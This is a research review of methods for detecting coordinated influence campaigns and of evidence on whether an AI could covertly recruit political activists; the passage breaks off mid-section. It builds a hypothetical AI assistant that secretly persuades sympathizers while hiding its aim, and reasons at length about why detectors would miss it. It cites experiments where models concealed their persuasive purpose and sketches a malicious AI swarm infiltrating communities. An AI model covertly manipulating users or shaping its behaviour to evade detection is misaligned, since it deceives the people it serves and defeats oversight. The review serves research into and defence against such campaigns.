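In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the genuine channels with AI agents that imitated them, so they could watch a campaign influence others. When ordinary simulated channels could see campaign posts, some began publishing the story in their own words. In each of two runs with reworded posts, 15 channels published the story this way, and the meaning detector misclassified 11 of them as members of the campaign. They conclude that the channels a campaign influences are among those a detector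 is most likely to misclassify as part of it.

The result is suggestive because influenced channels are the closest thing in this research to persuaded followers. But the detector wrongly flagged more than half of the 120 channels outside the campaign, including about half of those that had not repeated the story, so influenced channels were only moderately more likely to be flagged. It did so mainly because the AI agents all wrote alike. By the detector's measure, the typical simulated channel was about 40 times more similar to its neighbors than the typical real one. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that posts on real platforms could also become more alike as more ordinary users write with AI, which would make campaigns harder to detect.

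#### Changes in behavior

Another approach examines how accounts' habits change rather than what they say. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) turns each account's history into a string of symbols. T stands for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause, so an account that replied, waited, posted, waited and reposted becomes "p.T.r". A similar string records whether the posts contained text, links, hashtags or images. In the version that worked best on coordinated accounts, the researchers split the strings into sessions at each long break and measure how much each session differs from the one before.

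One of their measures uses file compression. Let C(s) be the length of session s after compression. The distance between sessions s₁ and s₂ is the difference between C(s₁s₂) and the smaller of C(s₁) and C(s₂), divided by the larger of the two. If the sessions compress to 40 and 50 bytes separately and to 55 bytes together, the distance is (55 − 40)/50, or 0.3, which means they have a lot in common. If they compress to 90 bytes together, the distance is 1, which means they share nothing that the compressor can use. A classifier then compares the spread of an account's distances with those of accounts whose status is known. Genuine users tended to change moderately between sessions. Some bots hardly changed and others changed drastically, while accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways.

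On 32 campaigns from Twitter's archive, the method averaged an F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign) and recall (the share of campaign accounts that the method flags). The older methods averaged 0.53 for shared retweets, 0.56 for shared hashtags and 0.76 for synchronized activity. The shared-retweet method's score varied widely depending on what each campaign's accounts did, with 0.95 or higher on four campaigns and zero on nine.

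The results were different for a botnet of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write its posts and promoted cryptocurrency scams. Matching retweets and matching activity both scored 0.99, and the new method scored 0.94. Varying the text with AI didn't hide the bots, because they amplified each other's posts and were active at different times from the human accounts.

The study's main weakness is that its test was easier than real detection. Half of the accounts in each sample belonged to the campaign, and the classifier labeled each account using the correct labels of all the others. In practice, an investigator would face far more genuine accounts than false ones and would have few or no labels for a new campaign. All the data also predate Twitter's renaming to X. Ariyarathne and colleagues note that some campaigns were hard to separate from ordinary users, especially as some employ real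 people.

#### Detecting AI-written text

A third approach looks for signs that an AI wrote the messages. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) argues that judging messages one at a time wastes information, because a campaign consists of many related messages. Grimme inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of posts, trained several detectors to recognize them, and then combined the results by user, period and topic. A burst of probable AI text on one topic from a few accounts would count as an artificial micro-campaign. The best detector used RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often train to classify text, and the combined method recovered clear campaigns from the artificial data. The method also found increasing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election.

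The election result is harder to interpret than the controlled test because there is no list of the campaigns that were actually running. Citizens who used a chatbot to polish their own opinions about the same debate could produce some of the same pattern.

Detectors of this kind can be precise. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of the months before the same election, reports that 87% to 97% of the messages its detector labeled as AI-written really were, in a test set of about 2,000. The study favored precision over finding every AI-written message, to avoid accusing legitimate users. But such scores depend on how researchers produce the test messages. According to *When Detection Fails* (2025), most studies have a model paraphrase existing human posts, without evidence that anyone uses AI this way. It instead extracts the topic and stance of a human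 tweet and has a model write a new tweet from those, which is closer to how a campaign would probably work.

### Why authenticity is harder to measure

Public data show much more about coordination than about authenticity, which partly explains the limited success that Cinelli and colleagues reported. Mannocci and colleagues divide coordination into actors, activities and goals. A similarity network records activities in detail, but it records actors only as account names and doesn't record goals. The participants may not share a goal, or may not have an explicit one. Two clusters can therefore have the same structure even if a ministry pays for one and enthusiasts make up the other.

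Researchers also lack enough known examples of genuine and false coordinated groups to train a detector of inauthentic coordination. For false groups, they mostly rely on platforms' lists of removed accounts, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out are incomplete and biased toward what platforms can already detect. Telegram doesn't publish such a list. Comparable lists of genuine groups are much harder to find. Schoch and colleagues used one group, the vaccination campaign, which they classified as genuine because they saw no indication of astroturfing.

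As a result, the comparison accounts in most of these tests are ordinary users who aren't coordinating. A high score shows that a detector can tell a campaign from unconnected individuals. It is much weaker evidence that the detector could tell a campaign from a well-organized charity, because the test included few or no such organizations.

#### Like-minded people

Homophily, the tendency of like-minded people to be connected and to act alike without influencing one another, is a major source of false positives. Suppose 200 beekeepers follow the same three experts and repost most of their posts, which hardly anyone else shares. TF-IDF removes the effect of items that everyone shares but gives a high weight to items that only a small community shares, so the beekeepers look as similar to each other as the staff of a troll farm.

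Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how such errors vary between groups of channels. When they set the meaning detector to catch 80% of the campaign that was hardest to detect, it wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of channels that compile open-source intelligence and 27% of channels aligned with Iran. It wrongly flagged 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The pattern varied with the detector and the period. During the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, the detector that matched overlapping words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). The groups with the most errors tended to relay the same sources.

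These channels are "genuine" only in the sense that they didn't belong to the campaigns the researchers had inserted. Some may have been coordinating for their own reasons, and nobody has a list of which ones were. This uncertainty affects every false positive rate that researchers measure on real data.

#### Activists who coordinate openly

People who organize in public can match a campaign's behavior even more closely than like-minded strangers do. If a union asks its members to post a prepared message at noon, a rule that links accounts posting the same text within one minute will connect many of them. That link is correct because the members did coordinate, and it becomes a false positive only if someone treats it as evidence of deception. Cinelli and colleagues give online fan communities as a harmless example of human coordination.

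The election study by Cinelli and colleagues found that the accounts it classed as coordinated retweeted sooner than others, appeared nearer the start of retweet chains, and drew in slightly more people. This behavior alone reveals little, because both paid operators and party volunteers who spend the final weeks of a campaign waiting for their leader's next post might act this way.

Some researchers measure propaganda as well as coordination to identify groups that may be doing harm. This can help a platform decide where to look first, but it doesn't show whether a group is authentic, since sincere people also spread propaganda. Antonakaki and Ioannidis advise against using any of the detectors they tested without human review.

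### What the methods would return on the running example

No study has tested these methods on a group like the 15,000 active people in the running example, so what follows is inferred from how they work and how they performed in other cases.

A search for identical text would find almost nothing, as it did in the German vaccination campaign. AI-text detectors would correctly classify most of the posts as human-written. They might flag posts by followers who had an AI polish their wording, but they might also flag posts by users with no connection to the cause who had done the same.

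Shared links would connect some followers, because people who sign a petition often post the link to it. Two followers who each shared ten items and had only the petition in common would have a similarity score of 0.1 if all items were weighted equally. If thousands of people had posted the link, TF-IDF would probably lower the score further. A cluster might appear if the cause had only a few websites and everyone kept linking to them, but it would also include people who had never used the assistant.

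Timing would add little evidence of coordination if the conversations took place on different days and people acted when it suited them. If the assistant urged everyone to post on the same evening, a burst of posts would follow, but a scheduled vote or news of a scandal can also produce one.

A detector that matches meaning is the most likely to flag some of the followers, since all 15,000 are arguing for the same thing, but their low volume of posts would make them hard to detect. In the Telegram experiment, a campaign did not stand out when its channels each pushed a vague story once a day. Many of the followers would post about the cause less often than that, among posts on other subjects. A lower threshold would bring in more of them, along with the 5,000 who would have acted anyway and sympathizers who had never spoken to the assistant.

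A change in an account's behavior may indicate that its owner has become an activist, but it doesn't show whether an AI persuaded them. Ariyarathne and colleagues suggest that an account deserves attention if it shifts from personal content to spreading links to outside websites. A follower who used to post holiday photos and now posts petitions fits that description, whatever their reason for joining the movement. To tell these cases apart, the classifier would need labeled examples of people whom an AI had persuaded, and no such collection exists.

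Infrastructure signals would show 15,000 people using their own phones and home connections, apart from a few families and housemates who share them. Private login data, normally a platform's greatest advantage over outside researchers, would be of little use here.

An investigator would therefore get, at most, a cluster of accounts that support the same cause. The methods could not separate the 10,000 from the 5,000, or show whether an assistant had recruited anyone. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that separating a campaign from the people it has persuaded will require other evidence, such as account histories, network positions over time and the direction of influence. Their suggestion assumes that the campaign has accounts that influence others. In the running example the influence comes from private conversations, so a platform that traced it back through its own data would find ordinary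 people who had apparently made up their own minds.

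## Why sincere followers leave fewer traces than hired ones

Schoch and colleagues could detect most campaign accounts because so many of them posted the same message at almost the same moment. This is a strange mistake for a secret campaign, since the organizer wants the accounts to look like unconnected citizens. They attribute this mistake to organizers hiring people to do the posting whose priorities differ from their own.

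### Why hired posters copy text and keep office hours

The explanation comes from principal–agent theory, which covers cases where one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to do a job but can't easily see how much effort the agent makes. Political scientists had already used it to explain problems in on-the-ground election campaigns. In a covert online campaign, the organizer is the principal, who wants original posts from believable personas. The agents want to earn their wages with as little work as possible.

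If a supervisor demands 100 posts a day, writing original ones at five minutes each would take a worker more than eight hours. Pasting the same few texts into several accounts, at 20 seconds a post, would take about 33 minutes. A supervisor who only counts posts can't tell the difference, and close monitoring is expensive.

Schoch and colleagues therefore expected hired agents to copy text, post in bursts and stop work when unsupervised. The campaigns Twitter disclosed fit this description. Their accounts posted mostly during office hours, while ordinary users in the same countries were more active in the evening. Activity fell at weekends, and campaigns linked to Muslim-majority countries such as Iran took Fridays off. Groups of accounts also started and stopped together, as they would if one worker ran several from a desktop program.

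Some of the matches between accounts are hard to explain unless their operators shared a workplace. The Internet Research Agency ran accounts that posed as Black Lives Matter activists and others that posed as Trump supporters, yet matching posts connected both sides in a single network. *How to Manipulate Social Media* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2017) sorted the South Korean secret service's accounts into three groups by activity and wording, and found that the groups corresponded to several agents identified in court documents.

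This evidence doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from laziness. Schoch and colleagues acknowledge that accounts may also act together because their operators receive instructions at the same time. Both causes produce matching posts, so investigators hardly need to separate them to catch trolls. The distinction is very important for the running example, because sincere people may not want to cheat an employer but can still act on the same instruction at the same moment.

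### When participants believe in the cause

If shirking produces the traces, people who believe in the cause should leave fewer of them. This is an inference from the theory, and no study has tested it on a movement with a known hidden director. Someone who wants a bill to pass has no reason to fake effort. They write to convince their friends, mention whatever persuaded them, and post when they have time. Copied text, bursts of posts and posting during office hours should fall toward the levels of an ordinary grassroots movement.

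Participants in the German vaccination campaign rarely posted matching messages, and they were active at much the same hours and on the same days as random users. The campaign had no known hidden organizer, so it can't show whether sincere people would behave this way under one.

Research on Iran comes closer to that question. In 2022, the death of Mahsa Amini in the custody of the morality police set off mass protests against the government. In *It is not all automated and false*, Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026) studied the accounts that opposed the protests on Persian-language Twitter. They collected 78,088 tweets that each received more than 1,000 likes in a day, and five human coders read the profiles and posts. They identified 1,388 accounts that supported the government and judged that 84% of them were probably not part of a coordinated inauthentic campaign. Most belonged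 to real people, many of them prominent.

This happened in a country whose Revolutionary Guards claim to have two thousand "cyber battalions". The coders couldn't tell from public posts whether these supporters acted without direction or were directed in ways that left no visible sign. The sample also includes only popular tweets, which favors well-known people and leaves out hired accounts that nobody read. The study therefore shows that a government can have many influential online defenders who look independent, but it doesn't show whether they are independent.

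### Volunteers who post supplied text

The 2019 Indian general election shows the limits of the inference. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined more than 600 public WhatsApp groups that supported the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the ruling party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. They found messages organizing 75 campaigns to push a hashtag onto Twitter's trending list. Each message gave a hashtag, a date and a starting time, and linked to a document of ready-made tweets, about 60 on average.

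One message asked supporters to post #ModiMeinHaiDum, a slogan praising Modi's strength, at 9 a.m. on March 19. By 9:05, 68 users had posted almost 500 of the ready-made tweets. The hashtag was trending across India by 9:30 and kept trending until 5 p.m. Of the 75 campaigns, 69 produced a nationwide trend, although on average only 141 people per campaign posted the supplied text unchanged.

Jakesch and colleagues found no sign that anyone paid these people. Most joined only one or two campaigns, which would be unusual for paid staff or bots, and the researchers have little doubt that the occasional participants were genuine supporters. A small core was more closely tied to the party. The 3% of participants who joined more than five campaigns posted 21% of the ready-made tweets, and many of the most active described themselves as members of the BJP's social media wing. Modi's official app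 also offered the same tweets for 42 of the campaigns, which ties the party directly to those campaigns.

These genuine supporters still left the traces that the theory attributes to hired ones. They posted together because the organizer had given them all a starting time. One alert told them not to just copy the sample tweets ("please alter it a bit"), but many saved effort by posting the text unchanged or changing a single word. People who care about an election may not mind whether their posts look spontaneous. As a result, more than 20% of the original tweets in every one of the 75 campaigns repeated others, a level that hashtags for Indian cities almost never reached.

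The study identified participants by their copied tweets, so it would have missed supporters who read the alert and wrote something original. It therefore can't show how common such copying is among sincere people. It does show that sincerity alone doesn't remove the traces. If an organizer supplies sentences and a starting time, willing people will reproduce both. The followers in the running example receive no sentences, so they have nothing to copy. Whether they act at the same time depends on whether the assistant suggests a time.

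### Recruits who are wrong about the organizer

The Indian volunteers could at least see that someone was organizing them on behalf of a party. Other sincere participants have been mistaken about who was behind a campaign. The best-known are the Americans who attended rallies that the Internet Research Agency organized while posing as American activists.

Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, identified dozens of these rallies, according to passages of his report quoted in KUT's *Confederate rally in Houston cited in Mueller report as earliest evidence* (2019). The earliest was a Confederate rally planned for the Houston area in November 2015, and others followed after the election. Some drew few people or none, while others drew hundreds.

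Newsy's *Mueller report shows how Russia used Facebook in election* describes how agency staff sent private messages asking Facebook users to attend an event, then encouraged one of them to coordinate it and speak to the press. According to the US indictment of the agency, staff sometimes paid people's expenses (Fortune, 2018). KCUR (2018) reported that they also tried to get signs for one pro-Trump rally through an unwitting Trump campaign volunteer, and that by late August 2016 they had a list of more than 100 Americans they had been dealing with. At a rally supposedly in support of Hillary Clinton, they arranged for an American to hold a sign with an invented quotation of her praising sharia law.

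Mueller's team found no evidence that any American knowingly coordinated with the agency, as VICE's *How Russian trolls screwed with America according to the Mueller report* notes. CNN (2019) reported that Trump campaign officials, critics of Trump and the media had all unwittingly promoted the agency's messages.

Investigators could trace the agency's false personas back to St. Petersburg, but they would have learned little from the marchers' own behavior. In 2017, the Daily Beast linked rallies in Florida to the Facebook page Being Patriotic, one of the accounts that Facebook had removed over suspected Russian ties. Fortune (2017) reported that the removals also destroyed much of the evidence of how many people had turned out. An AI assistant, by contrast, doesn't need a false persona to reach people, since its users already know they are talking to an AI.

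#### Movements that operators join

In most of the rally cases, the operators had to find people who already cared about something. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) argues that research on bots and paid trolls neglects such people. It treats influence operations as work that operators and online crowds do together, and compares three cases that differ in how much of the work the operators controlled.

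The Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation was the most tightly organized. Supervisors gave workers topics for each shift, though the workers invented their own personas. About 300 accounts posing as politically active Americans received 85% of all retweets of the agency's English-language accounts. Even so, the agency first tweeted about Black Lives Matter some 18 months after the movement began, trying to steer what other people had built.

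In the second case, accounts campaigned against the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in rebel-held Syria. The critics outnumbered the group's defenders on Twitter by about 40% and posted about three times as much. Most of the core accounts seemed to belong to real activists, with a few apparent agents of foreign governments among them. Russian state media promoted some of the campaign's leading voices. Typically, one activist would quote a post favorable to the White Helmets and tag a list of others, who then attacked it. Members learned this routine by watching it, so nobody had to give orders.

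The third group spread conspiracy theories about mass shootings. Its members were mostly true believers, and each new shooting was enough to start another round of theories. Websites linked to the Russian and Iranian governments helped sustain these rounds but did not start them.

In these cases, sincere and directed behavior are harder to tell apart than the theory suggests. The White Helmets' critics arrived in bursts without central instructions, so a burst is weak evidence that someone is directing a campaign. Starbird and colleagues also warn that they could not have seen private coordination, and that some apparent activists may have been paid agents. They conclude that rules against coordinated inauthentic behavior work poorly once "real people, sincerely participating" carry a campaign forward.

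Starbird described the trend in a 2019 talk at Stanford University. Axios' *Human actors are changing the spread of disinformation* (2019) likened it to campaigns "switching from employees to volunteers". Researchers now call the result participatory disinformation. *Data Visualization Influencers* (2026), for example, applies the term to misleading charts that witting and unwitting users of X create and spread together. Starbird and colleagues cite a much older example, "The Ring", a network of neighborhood volunteers in Nazi Germany who adapted national propaganda to local conditions. A shopkeeper with no obvious party connection was more convincing than a party member, who was obliged to say the right things.

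### Five kinds of participant

The table arranges participants roughly from least to most sincere, though a troll may agree with an employer and a paid influencer may admire a client. The closest example here to a paid influencer is from Michael Bloomberg's US presidential campaign, which hired people to post its messages on social media. Jakesch and colleagues recount that Twitter suspended their accounts for manipulation and spam. A later section covers more recent campaigns that have paid influencers without disclosing it.

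| Participant | Who writes | Who decides the timing | What the participant knows | What exposed a real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired troll (Internet Research Agency) | The worker, on assigned topics | The employer, through shifts | That the job is to deceive | An activist who took a job there undercover, and later official investigations |
| Paid influencer (Bloomberg campaign) | Largely the client | Usually the client | Who is paying | Twitter's enforcement of its spam rules |
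| Volunteer posting supplied text (India) | The organizer | The organizer | That there is an organizer, and which party it favors | Researchers who joined the WhatsApp groups |
| Unwitting recruit (2016 rallies) | The recruit, with some material from the organizer | The organizer, who sets the date | That there is an organizer, but not its real identity | The organizer's false personas |
| Persuaded follower (running example) | The follower | The follower, unless the assistant suggests a time | That an AI discussed the cause, but not that it had an aim | No known case |

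More sincere participants tend to know less about the operation, so they have less to reveal. Lyudmila Savchuk, the activist who worked undercover at the Internet Research Agency, could describe its shifts and supervisors. A member of an Indian WhatsApp group could show a journalist the message with the hashtag and starting time. An American who helped at a rally could hand over messages from a person who turned out not to exist. A persuaded follower has only a conversation in which an assistant made a case for something, and that conversation may look ordinary.

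### Cyborg propaganda

Cyborg propaganda removes much of the effort that the Indian organizers struggled to get from their volunteers. Those organizers had to ask people to vary the text, and many didn't. An AI can do the varying before the text reaches them. Kunst and colleagues describe the process as a loop with four stages:

1. **Directive.** An organizer uses a central app to issue an instruction, such as to oppose a new tax bill. Software that monitors social media can suggest what to say and when. On an "autopilot" setting, an AI picks divisive issues and drafts the instructions with little human involvement.
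2. **AI-written variants.** A language model combines the instruction with what the system knows about each user, including their background and past posts. It writes a different message for every user in something like that person's own voice.
3. **Human posting.** Each user gets a notification, looks at the suggested text and posts it, perhaps with just two taps. The app may offer points or money to keep people taking part.
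4. **Feedback.** The software tracks how readers respond. The organizer adjusts the next instruction accordingly, and the most successful messages help to train the model for the next round.

Finding people to post the text is harder than producing it, so campaigns have an incentive to get their users to report the political leanings of friends, relatives and neighbors. Organizers can then match these reports against public voter registers.

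#### Evidence that it exists

Kunst and colleagues assembled this loop from several products, and the evidence for each product covers only part of the loop. Organizers used Act.IL, a pro-Israel app active until 2022, to ask civilians to amplify political messages. The Digital Forensic Research Lab analyzed the app in 2019. Act.IL is good evidence that people will post on central instructions, but it dates from before AI could cheaply write a convincing message for each user.

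Leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates content. The documents, which researchers at Vanderbilt University and Doublethink Lab examined independently, link the system to campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. They provide evidence for the monitoring and AI-writing stages of cyborg propaganda. But nothing in Kunst and colleagues' summary indicates that real citizens posted the material from their own accounts, so GoLaxy is a weaker example of cyborg propaganda than its prominence in their argument suggests.

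LogiVote, which has confirmed clients, is the closest match because it combines AI-written comments with real people's accounts. A 2026 investigative report found that the company was marketing it to mainstream campaign professionals across the political spectrum. This evidence establishes that the product exists and has customers, but not how many people post its comments or whether the comments persuade anyone. Kunst and colleagues base their account of another company, Greenfly, on its own promise to "synchronize an army of advocates".

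The full four-stage loop is therefore still partly inferred. Its parts exist, and at least one company sells AI-written text together with human posting, but Kunst and colleagues do not document any campaign in which all four stages demonstrably worked together.

#### How a persuaded follower differs

Cyborg propaganda is the closest documented parallel to the running example. Both involve real people with real accounts, an AI, and a center the audience can't see. Both also avoid the copied sentences that exposed the hired trolls and the Indian volunteers.

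The main difference is that in cyborg propaganda, the AI writes words for people who have agreed to post them, whether they are committed partisans or just want the reward. In the running example, it persuades followers to adopt a belief or act on one, and they choose their own words. Cyborg participants also know that the app they installed sends them instructions, even if they don't know who is behind the instructions. Persuaded followers have received advice that they have no reason to see as part of a campaign.

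Hired followers may become sincere ones. Starbird and colleagues observed that people who kept spreading a campaign's messages increasingly treated this as part of their identity. Kunst and colleagues call for long-term studies of whether posting AI-written arguments changes the political attitudes of the people who post them. If it does, someone who joined for the points could come to believe in the cause and no longer need the app.

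Hired followers are also easier to control than sincere ones. The organizer of a cyborg campaign can change the message in the morning and have thousands of people posting the new one by noon. An assistant that wanted its 10,000 followers to switch from petitions to a boycott would have to persuade them again, and some would refuse because they thought a boycott was a bad idea. Principal–agent theory applies to both groups, but hired agents shirk, while sincere followers work hard for the cause as they understand it, which may not be what the director wants. Starbird and colleagues note that unpaid supporters sometimes take a campaign's messages in unpredictable directions.

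Sincere followers leave few traces because they decide for themselves what to do, which also makes them hard to direct. A director could regain some control by telling everyone what to do and when, but this would bring back the synchronized behavior that made the Indian campaigns visible.

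## Whether an AI can recruit followers by persuasion

In the running example, conversations with 100,000 sympathizers produce 10,000 extra activists. Whether an AI could do this depends on how many people it can get to talk to it and how readily they act afterward. If it needs fake accounts to find recruits, platforms may be able to detect it with the methods they already use.

### Petition signing after a short conversation

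Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant rated their support for a real petition, on a subject such as voting reform or the treatment of pigs, and then talked with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. The researchers told the models to get the participant to sign without revealing this purpose. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

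Afterwards, participants could sign the petition on a separate website. They had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organization behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

In the first experiment, the conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points, or about one extra signature for every eight people. In the second, which used prompts designed to produce action, it raised signing by 19.7 points, or about one extra signature for every five people. The running example needs an increase of 10 points, which is quite modest by comparison if signing a petition counts as acting and all 100,000 people have the conversation.

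The experiments give little support for the idea that an AI gets people to act by first changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. They found no significant correlation between how much each one changed opinions and how much it raised signing (r = 0.05 and r = 0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation). With so few combinations and strategies to compare, they could have missed a moderate relationship.

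Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies at producing signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

### Why mobilized sympathizers look like natural supporters

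Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also separated people who already supported their petition from everyone else. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated, but it fits the distinction political scientists draw between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters.

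The distinction between converting people and mobilizing those who already agree matters for detection because converts' new views conflict with their old ones. If an AI turned pig farmers into animal rights campaigners, their friends would notice and their old posts would contradict the new ones. A journalist who interviewed several of them might well ask what had changed their minds. Someone who worried about pigs last year and signs a petition about them this year shows no such change of view.

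A crowd of mobilized sympathizers would also resemble the cause's usual supporters in age, hometown and political loyalty, because the AI would have drawn it from the same population. Opinion polls might show hardly any change. In the second experiment, average support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), while signing rose by almost 20 points. Studies that find AI has small effects on opinion therefore don't rule out a large effect on activism.

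These experiments provide much less evidence about whether an AI could sustain a movement. The researchers secured participants' attention by paying them. Signing a petition is also easy, whereas going to a meeting takes an evening and writing a post under one's own name may annoy friends or an employer. The researchers measured some further help for the cause during the same session. In the first experiment, for example, the conversation raised donations to the petition's sponsor by 8 pence on average. But they didn't report whether participants did anything for the cause in the weeks afterwards.

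### Donations and lasting effects

Donating takes a little more commitment than signing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI competed with 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. The canvassers were experienced and well paid, so this is a strong result for the AI, but the gifts were small change that participants had only just received.

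The effects of such conversations also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that 36% to 42% of the effect on political attitudes remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that more than half of a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration remained after five weeks. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. The AI had initially moved political attitudes by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, but only 1.9 points remained after five to ten months.

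| Study | What the AI changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political attitudes | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Attitudes to immigration | Five weeks | About 57% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Political attitudes | Five to ten months | About 14% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Donations | About four and a half months | Too little to detect |

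The studies used different models and topics, so the rows don't form a single curve. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments had not faded after two weeks, but only about 45 people contributed to that result, and the researchers had removed two outliers.

The donation result is the most relevant to a movement because it concerns action. It suggests that activists recruited through a single conversation would drift away within months unless something else kept them involved. The assistant could talk to them again, although Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. Or the cause's own organizations could take over, and the AI would no longer control what it had started. Everyone who signed a petition in the earlier experiments had agreed to receive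 emails from its sponsor, so an ordinary charity could have asked them to do more.

### The cost of getting people to talk

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doubts that these experimental results will translate into much real influence (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). Simon accepts that chatbots can persuade but calls this the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder.

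To measure the cost of getting people's attention, Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI about politics. It cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, including those in which the person typed only one statement. When they offered $1 for taking part, they got 102 conversations for about $264, including the payments. They estimated that on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation would cost $2.39.

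Chen and colleagues calculated that the chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, assuming that each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising. But the comparison heavily favors the chatbot. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1%. For the chatbot, they assumed that the full effect would survive. Using the experts' median answer, 14%, would lower the cost of video advertising to about $7 per voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people who came through Meta engaged with it less than paid survey participants did.

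Their figures still help estimate what an outsider would have to spend. At the price of the paid advertisement, 100,000 conversations would cost about $264,000. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, and at the same response rate about 8 million would have to see it. A government or an industry lobby could afford this, but advertising on that scale is a poor way to stay hidden.

Besides buying attention, an AI might persuade people who already use it, approach strangers through accounts it runs, or rely on its followers to recruit others.

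### Users who come to the assistant

A popular assistant already has an audience, but most of its users want help with something unrelated to any cause it might promote. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much an assistant could persuade such users while hiding that aim. They built a working assistant with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it.

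For eight weeks, one version of the assistant quietly argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to raise the policy at most once per conversation, and only where it fit naturally, such as when someone asked about the economy. Other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

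The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign shifted it by 1 point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. Only a third of users had seen a mention of basic income in the first five weeks, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggested topics on the home page. Even with these changes, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in that group never saw a mention.

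Rarity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated that the argument moved even the users who received it by only 0.068 standard deviations, and people with more openings for it were no more persuaded. The assistant's remarks about the policy were also short, at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew with repetition.

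Users with the modified assistant were also slightly more likely to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

This is the best available test of a hidden aim in ordinary use, but the assistant argued against what people believed, whereas the one in the running example talks to people who already agree with it. The researchers also measured opinions, and the assistant never asked anyone to do anything. If mobilizing sympathizers is a different process from changing minds, a weak effect on opponents' opinions is a poor guide to how many sympathizers would act.

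An assistant looking for sympathizers could also wait for users to raise the cause, which would give it a reason to discuss the cause at length, as in the experiments where AI had large effects. But few conversations are political. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, about 5.75% of US conversations with its Claude assistant in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Any one cause would account for a much smaller share.

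A small share of a very large audience can still be enough. Suppose 100 million people each have one conversation a week with an assistant, and one conversation in a thousand concerns the cause. The assistant would talk to 100,000 interested people a week. Some would already be activists and so would not count toward the 10,000, since people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more engaged than average. Even so, the company behind a popular assistant, or someone who had tampered with it, could plausibly find enough sympathizers without using fake accounts, while a newcomer with a few thousand users could not.

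### Accounts that an AI runs

An AI without a large audience would have to seek people out. Schroeder and colleagues describe how a malicious AI swarm might do this. They define such a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The swarm could map a social network, find receptive communities and join them with appeals suited to each. It could run enormous numbers of small tests and spread whatever worked. It might stay at the edges of a network, where mobilization often begins.

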